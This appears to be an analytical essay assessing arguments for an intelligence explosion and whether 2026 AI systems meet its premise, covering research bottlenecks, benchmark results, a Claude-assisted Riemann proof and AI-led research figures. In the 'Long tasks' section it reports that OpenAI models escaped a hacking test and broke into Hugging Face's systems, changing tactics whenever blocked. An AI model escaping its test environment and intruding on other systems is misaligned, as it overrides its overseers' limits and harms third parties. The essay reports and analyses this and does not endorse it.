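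This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate from 2024, and another estimate they list is tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be enough. But if the engineers' true speed-up was only twofold, each point would be worth about 4 percent, which is too little at either rate of efficiency growth.

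The 9 percent is also an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also report that studies of past progress, in AI software as well as in industries such as farming and semiconductors, have found *φ* below 1. This means that a fixed amount of research labour wouldn't make progress accelerate. It doesn't show what happens when the labour grows with the technology, which is what matters once machines do the research.

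A strong AI that could replace a whole research team would increase research effort far more than a coding assistant does, so the third quantity's present value is a poor guide to whether the conditional holds. The calculation gives some reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but very little reason to doubt that strong AI would start one.

### Waiting for experiments

An explosion could also stall because one part of the work is hard to speed up. Thorstad illustrates this with an algorithm in which only nine-tenths of the work can go faster. Even if that part took no time, the whole algorithm would run at most ten times faster.

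He concludes that even one bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, but the arithmetic shows only that it would limit the speed-up. If AI research became ten times faster and stayed that fast, it would make a decade's progress in a year, which might well be enough to reach superintelligence within the decades Chalmers allows.

Cunningham and colleagues show how one bottleneck could turn an explosion into a brief spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one. If each needs 50 hours of computing, speeding up the first will at most halve the total. Progress looks dramatic until the first process takes almost no time, then stops unless AI learns to improve the second.

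Experiments are a likely bottleneck in AI research. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent to train the final versions of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If better researchers need proportionally more experiments, adding machine researchers without adding chips won't help much. Adding them may help a great deal if they can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. One attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

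The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who worked with programs that improve through artificial evolution, thinks the need for testing rules out a runaway. Such programs work well when a computer can accurately simulate the problem, as with some electronic circuits, but poorly in most of the real world. He adds that evolving a better program for evolving programs is useless, because nobody can tell how well the new program will do without running it.

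Szabo is right that someone has to run the program, but for AI software this is feasible, though it takes time and computing power. Researchers can train the new system and measure its performance without simulating a patient or a national economy. They can also try an idea on a small model first, though this saves less time than it might because some improvements show their full value only in large models.

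Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example of this, in which a model's capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is the computing power used to train it and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two quantities. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A machine could then invent brilliant algorithms and still have to wait for more chips. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for why past improvements have favoured large models. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that work without them.

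Some research may have to happen in sequence, even with plenty of chips. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues, in a report cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research. These limits reduce *λ* in the growth equation. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

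### Chips, energy and the limits of physics

Making more chips requires mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad notes that new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars, that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He doesn't find it plausible that anyone could make all of these processes thousands of times more efficient overnight.

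That seems right, but Chalmers's argument allows decades. Chalmers also thinks the world has enough energy for many generations of machines, but how quickly people can build the plants to supply it matters more. If each generation needs double the power supply and a new power station takes five years to build, 49 generations would take 245 years, however clever the machines were. If most of the gains come from software, the machines could get much further with existing power stations.

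A successful AI company can also buy some of what it lacks. Revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, which lead to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their main calculation because they are slower, so the full system may be closer to acceleration than they calculate. But money can't always remove the obstacle. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In Chalmers's terms, such opposition is a defeater, not evidence that machines lack the ability to improve themselves.

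Szabo argues that physics must eventually flatten any exponential growth into an S-shaped curve. Computing depends on the number of particles that machines can reach. Even if the machines spread out in all directions at close to the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and any exponential curve eventually overtakes a cubic one.

This rules out a literal infinity, but the curve might flatten only after machines have far surpassed people. Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would come close to a true singularity. Walsh replies in effect that nobody knows where the limits on intelligence lie. They may not be near the human level, but we have little reason to be sure they are far beyond it. His caution is fair, but it supports uncertainty more than it supports his conclusion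 that a singularity is improbable.

Walsh also points out that many problems get harder much faster than computers improve. If each extra city doubles the work of finding the best delivery route, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve every problem, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer unless designing better minds is one of the problems that get harder this quickly. If every small gain in intelligence doubled the work needed for the next, the machines would have to double their research effort each time to keep the same pace.

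### Can the machines improve themselves at all?

Walsh's best objection may be that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition didn't improve deep learning; people had to do that. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general.

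Yampolskiy replies that a machine superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research, so it would improve intelligence if that is possible. He concedes that nobody knows whether it is possible, and calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. His reply works for any strong AI that can design machines, as Good's definition requires. A speech recogniser can't design machines, so its failure to improve itself isn't much evidence about an AI that can.

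Szabo doubts that anyone would want such a general machine. Modern economies depend on specialisation, and he expects specialised programs to beat a general intelligence in the market, as calculators beat people at arithmetic. But a program that specialises in designing AI systems is what an intelligence explosion needs. Chalmers's version of the argument in terms of particular abilities allows for this, since it requires only that some combination of abilities amplifies itself and improves others too. Szabo's argument is therefore a reason to expect a different kind of explosion, perhaps one that leaves some abilities behind, rather than no explosion.

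### The speed explosion

A singularity might not need strong AI at the start if human-level machines could make themselves faster. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky later summarized it. If computers double in speed after every two years of research, and human-level AI systems do the research, each doubling also speeds up the researchers. The doublings would then take two years, one year, six months and so on. As in the earlier calculation, the computers' speed would become infinite after four years.

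The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but the history of chips suggests that each takes more. Effort rose eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14 percent per doubling. Because the researchers become twice as fast each time while the work grows by only 14 percent, the total rises only from four years to about 4.7.

A fixed delay matters much more. Suppose each doubling also takes six months of factory work that faster thinking can't shorten. The steps then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, one year and so on, and never less than six months. Ten doublings take roughly nine years and make the researchers about 1,000 times faster, but their speed never becomes infinite. Progress would still be extraordinary, but exponential at best.

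Walsh objects that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that a dog might learn the game if it had thousands of years, and that speed can turn failure into success, as when a computer becomes fast enough to recognise live speech. The dog is a poor comparison here, though it seems to favour Walsh. People can already design faster chips, so a machine with the same ability could do it too, and more quickly.

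The speed explosion therefore doesn't require any machine to be more intelligent than a human. It doesn't end in superintelligence either, at least on Chalmers's stipulation that speed alone isn't intelligence. The fast machines would still have to design more intelligent ones, and the first of those to surpass every human would be above-human AI. The argument would then need the premise at a later step, although machines with centuries to think about the problem would have a better chance of building above-human AI than people do. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence soon dwindle, a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. For example, a fast enough machine that stayed at 1.21 times the human level could do a year's work in a morning.

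### Many ordinary minds

Copying could have a similar effect without making any single mind faster. If engineers can make a machine that does AI research as well as a professional, they can run as many copies as their chips allow, and every improvement in efficiency lets them run more. If *φ* + *λ* is above 1 in the growth equation, the increase in copies would accelerate progress even if none were more capable than today's professionals.

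The copies have to be good enough at research, since a million average people with no engineering training might make little progress. A million identical experts might all have the same idea, though emulating many different scientists would avoid some of this duplication.

This route starts from human-level AI with particular skills, which is a weaker premise than strong AI. Like the speed explosion, it still needs strong AI at a later step, because a growing population of human-level researchers is not itself a mind far beyond the human level. If none of them can design a more intelligent machine, the result may be very fast technological progress without superintelligence.

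### Enhanced human brains

People might also raise their own intelligence through genetics, drugs, surgery or education, and then use the added intelligence to find further enhancements. This process could start without AI, but it would probably be slow. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last and took 25 years to grow up and do research, it would take 49 generations, or about 1,200 years, to reach 100 times the present level. Drugs or surgery for adults could shorten the time considerably.

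Yampolskiy notes that people already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Chalmers expects the speed and structure of biological brains to limit how much they can be enhanced, so enhancement would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Hutter thinks physical and biological limits probably prevent a singularity based on drugs and genetic engineering alone.

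Implants could avoid some of these limits, but Chalmers counts people with implants as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be above-human AI and the premise would be true by definition. This classification also has a substantive basis, because, as Hutter points out, the growth in such a person would come from the artificial part, and the biological brain would eventually become superfluous. Biological enhancement alone does avoid the premise for as long as it can continue, but if superintelligence means a machine far more intelligent than people, the enhanced humans would still have to build one.

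### Starting below the human level

Chalmers allows that a system far below the human level could set off an intelligence explosion if it could improve itself or design better systems, and each resulting system could do the same. The improvement at each step might be only slight.

Chalmers's theoretical example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that improves itself. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles to using it to reach human-level AI. Evolution is a looser example because simple organisms eventually led to people without designing their descendants. Humans remain the clearest case of a system that may be able to create something more intelligent than itself, and Yampolskiy suspects that the minimum intelligence needed for self-improvement is close to the human level. He also warns that human-level intelligence might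 not be enough, because a machine at that level could fail to understand itself, just as people do.

If such a program did work, its makers wouldn't have to know how to build strong AI, or even human-level AI. But its descendants would have to pass through both levels on the way to superintelligence, so this route can't succeed if strong AI is impossible.

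## How far the systems of 2026 meet the premise

Some researchers think machines have already reached the first of these levels. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent in the same sense as individual people. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests.) But the premise requires the second level, strong AI. The systems of 2026 outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming but still seem worse than a good researcher at deciding what to work on.

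### The case for human-level AI

As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, Chen and his co-authors look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require a machine to know everything or do every cognitive task, because no person can, and they don't require it to work like a brain. They sort the evidence into three levels.

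| Level | What it takes | Do current models meet it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | The comment doesn't claim this, or think general intelligence requires it |

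ZDNet Korea's longer summary adds that a machine at the third level would consistently beat the leading experts in many fields. That is roughly what strong AI means, so even if the comment is right, it supports only Chalmers's first step, from no AI to human-level AI.

It is harder to say whether a machine at the expert level meets the premise. Very few people could win a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad, and even fewer could also solve doctoral-level problems in several sciences. Such a machine already surpasses the Turing test by a wide margin if the test's standard is an average person, but not if it has to surpass the most intelligent human, or everyone at everything, by that margin.

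Chen and his co-authors infer intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another, and answer most objections by comparing models with humans. They liken the falsehoods that models state with confidence to people's false memories. In reply to the objection that models have no bodies, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models also don't set their own goals, but Chen and his co-authors would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it wouldn't set its own goals either.

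### The replies

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, are not general intelligence. Companies can train models on the benchmarks or on very similar problems, and a model that does well on them may do much worse when conditions change slightly. They also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people withheld judgment while models tended to stay confident. Such overconfidence would be a serious weakness in a machine that designs other machines, because a designer has to recognise when a result is too weak to build on.

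Their argument about mechanism is less convincing than their argument about performance. They say behaviour can't establish whether a system is intelligent, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. But they take their definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter, whose measure depends only on what an agent does and how much reward it collects. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, however differently they work inside.

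Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also argues from mechanism. People built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text, so he sees no need to suppose that the models are intelligent to explain what they do. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour. A machine whose builders understood it completely could never meet this standard, whatever it could do. The objection may count against Searle's strong AI, but it doesn't show that a machine lacks ability, since engineers also know how chess programs work and those programs still win games.

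The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger version of the point in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people were making imitations. Similarly, a person who passes a law exam almost certainly has many other abilities that the exam didn't test, but a model trained on human writing may not have them. Maudlin concludes that good behaviour is not enough to show that a model is intelligent. Each ability that the premise requires therefore needs its own test.

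Part of the dispute is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, points out that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term that AI companies have used in many ways. Another reader of Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that the comment first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later treats tasks that need a body as irrelevant. He has a point, although designing AI software doesn't depend on those tasks.

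News reports often contrast the comment with a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. TechSpot reports 475 respondents, and van der Weij notes that 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the survey in March 2025, almost a year before the comment, so the respondents weren't judging the models that Chen and his co-authors describe. They were also answering a different question, since someone can doubt that more data and computing power will be enough and still accept that a later model, built partly by new methods, has reached the human level.

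### Mathematics

Current systems come closest to the superhuman level in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems between the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

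The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, but nobody had a confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of ½. This implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

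The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed four things within a day.

1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
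3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written in different programming languages.

An undetected mistake is therefore very unlikely. Most of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that by 25 November other Anthropic researchers had used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

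Alpöge's account suggests that he chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest technical work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how long the series had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

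This looks like the kind of discovery that the *Nature* comment places at its third level, except that a person was involved throughout. It was extraordinarily difficult, but one person may also have managed it without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through his 900-page draft.

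Understanding AI also raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. For an intelligence explosion, the ability that matters is designing AI systems. Some of that work is mathematical, and progress there could be quick. The rest includes judging which experiments are worth running, which a model can't check the way it can check a proof step with Lean.

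### Unfamiliar tasks

In ARC-AGI-3, the player enters a series of small game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People find this easy and can solve every environment. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that the best model scored 30.2 percent on 24 July. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent.

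That figure is for the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps track of. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare the model with others, and that score is better evidence of what the model can do without tailored help. But a company that wanted a machine to design its successor would give it the best software available, so the higher score is relevant too. The difference between the scores shows that the result depends partly on engineering outside the model, much as GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended on the persona prompt.

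The gap is larger in physical tasks. The computer scientist Yann LeCun pointed out in November that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). An AI doesn't have to drive to design other AIs, so the failure to drive is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. The amount of practice needed is more relevant, because if a machine needs thousands of expensive experiments to learn what a person would learn from twenty, thinking faster won't make up all the difference.

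### Long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle longer work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results, mostly on software tasks, that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports a rise from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every three months.

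A model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person twelve hours, though it may finish them much sooner. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected any failures, the model would complete it about 3 percent of the time.

In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a longer horizon requires extending the curve that relates success to task length past most of the evidence. For example, if a model completes 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, its odds of success at that length are 4 to 1. Its horizon, where the odds are 1 to 1, would be 64 hours if each doubling of task length halved the odds, or 32 hours if each doubling cut them to a quarter. Only results on longer tasks could show which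 is correct.

Sixteen hours is two working days, while developing a new leading model takes months. Some evidence from outside METR's tests suggests that AI systems can keep working towards a goal for days. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shivam cites a forensic report in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them. However, METR later found that about 700 agents had joined in, so the attack is weak evidence of how long one agent could work alone. Hackers also find out quickly whether an attempt has worked, while researchers often don't.

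### AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published most of the figures on how much AI research their models already do, and outsiders can't easily check these figures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides a small independent test.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's main codebase | Claude wrote more than 80% | Anthropic, self-reported |
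| Making training code faster | Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times, a skilled human about 4 times | Anthropic, internal test |
| An open problem in AI safety | Claude agents made 97% of the possible improvement, two researchers 23% in about a week | Anthropic, internal experiment |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |
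| "Automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements |
| Research questions from two unpublished papers | The original authors rejected both of the agents' results | Kirgis and colleagues, independent |

The share of code that models write is the least informative of these measures, because a model can write most of a program after an engineer has decided what the program should do, and more code isn't necessarily more progress.

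The second and third rows are more impressive because they compare the models with people on the same task, and the models win easily. In both cases, though, people had already defined success. Shivam notes that people chose the safety problem and wrote its scoring rules. Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain in its models' judgement when they choose their own goals, and that self-improvement of the kind Good described "is not inevitable".

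The 26 percent figure comes closest to measuring whether Claude can take over the research. But Claude leads this work under human supervision, and a model may overrate another version of itself. Even if the figure is accurate, the effect on the overall pace could be modest. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Anthropic would have commercial reasons to report such a doubling, so its failure to find one is more persuasive than its other figures.

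Under human direction, OpenAI's "intern" system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system like this could save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

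Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on questions that researchers had investigated in work not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions judged that neither result was good enough. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the same.

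Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the original researchers may have preferred approaches like their own. Both companies have also released stronger models since July. Still, in both the independent test and Anthropic's own account, the models can do the engineering, often faster than people, but are weaker at judging which ideas and results are worthwhile.

### Has the singularity begun?

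On 22 July 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity", and three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same on a podcast. In November, after Alpöge released his proof, Musk also said that superintelligence had arrived. Other executives and scientists disagreed, often because they used a different standard.

| Who | Position in 2026 | What they would count |
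|---|---|---|
| Altman | The singularity is under way | Rapid but gradual progress, with no fixed margin over people |
| Musk | The singularity and superintelligence have arrived | Superhuman results in some fields |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is in the "foothills" | A later event, for which current AI agents are a rehearsal |
| Marcus | Not close | At least expert ability at everything a person can do, and much more |
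| LeCun | Doubts that there is superintelligence | Ordinary physical skills as well as intellectual ones |
| Nick Bostrom | The "first stirrings" of self-improvement | Self-improvement by systems that keep learning |

Altman's claim that the singularity has begun is the most modest of its kind. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言* reports his view that progress is gradual, not explosive, that scientists are already two or three times as productive, and that superintelligence will arrive steadily. In a 2025 essay he described a "larval version" of self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code without help. His singularity is closer to the accelerating-change school that Yudkowsky describes than to Good's intelligence explosion, so he could be right even if no machine yet meets the premise.

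Musk judges AI by something like its highest single score. Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* quotes him as saying that AI is already superhuman in many fields, and his November post responded to one mathematical result. By that standard, AlphaGo was a superintelligence in 2016. The Riemann proof is better evidence than a game of Go, because it came from a model trained for general use and addressed a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But Musk didn't say which system he meant or how it did on anything else.

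At the other extreme, Marcus wants a machine to match the best human experts at all of ten tasks before anyone calls it AGI, and he expects even more of a singularity. The tasks, which Live Science says he devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. No person could do all ten, which is why Chen thinks that critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. Marcus's standard fits Good's definition well, but an intelligence explosion could start with a machine that was excellent at designing AI systems and bad at writing screenplays.

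Other critics ask whether AI is improving itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that even Altman believes the threshold has been crossed, since Altman recently expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy, who defended the possibility of a singularity against Walsh, also says that rapid progress is not the same as a singularity.

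Bostrom thinks current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Srugim reports a similar observation by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, that the model in the Hugging Face attack was exactly the same afterwards, having learned nothing from its success. The lack of continual learning would be a handicap in any long research project. But it doesn't rule out Good's process, because his machines improve by designing successors, and a company can train its next model on records of what the last one did.

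Several of the scientists and analysts in Shivam's article stress that current systems have no aims of their own. The economist Ajay Agrawal says that AI systems "do not want anything", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge points out that the models that attacked Hugging Face were still pursuing the score they had been told to maximise. This lack of aims doesn't rule out an explosion, because companies already want better models, and a machine that designed them on request would fit Good's argument as well as one that did so by choice.

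Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long used software to write software. He accepts that AI systems may become the main source of their own improvement, but thinks this is happening slowly. According to figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, people still direct most of the research, so it seems fair to call today's models very good tools.

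The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anyone could recognise the singularity while it was happening. From any point on an exponential curve, he says, the past looks flat and the future looks impossibly steep, so seeming to be at a turning point is no evidence of being at one. An engineer in 1980, watching the number of transistors on a chip double every two years, could have had the same impression.
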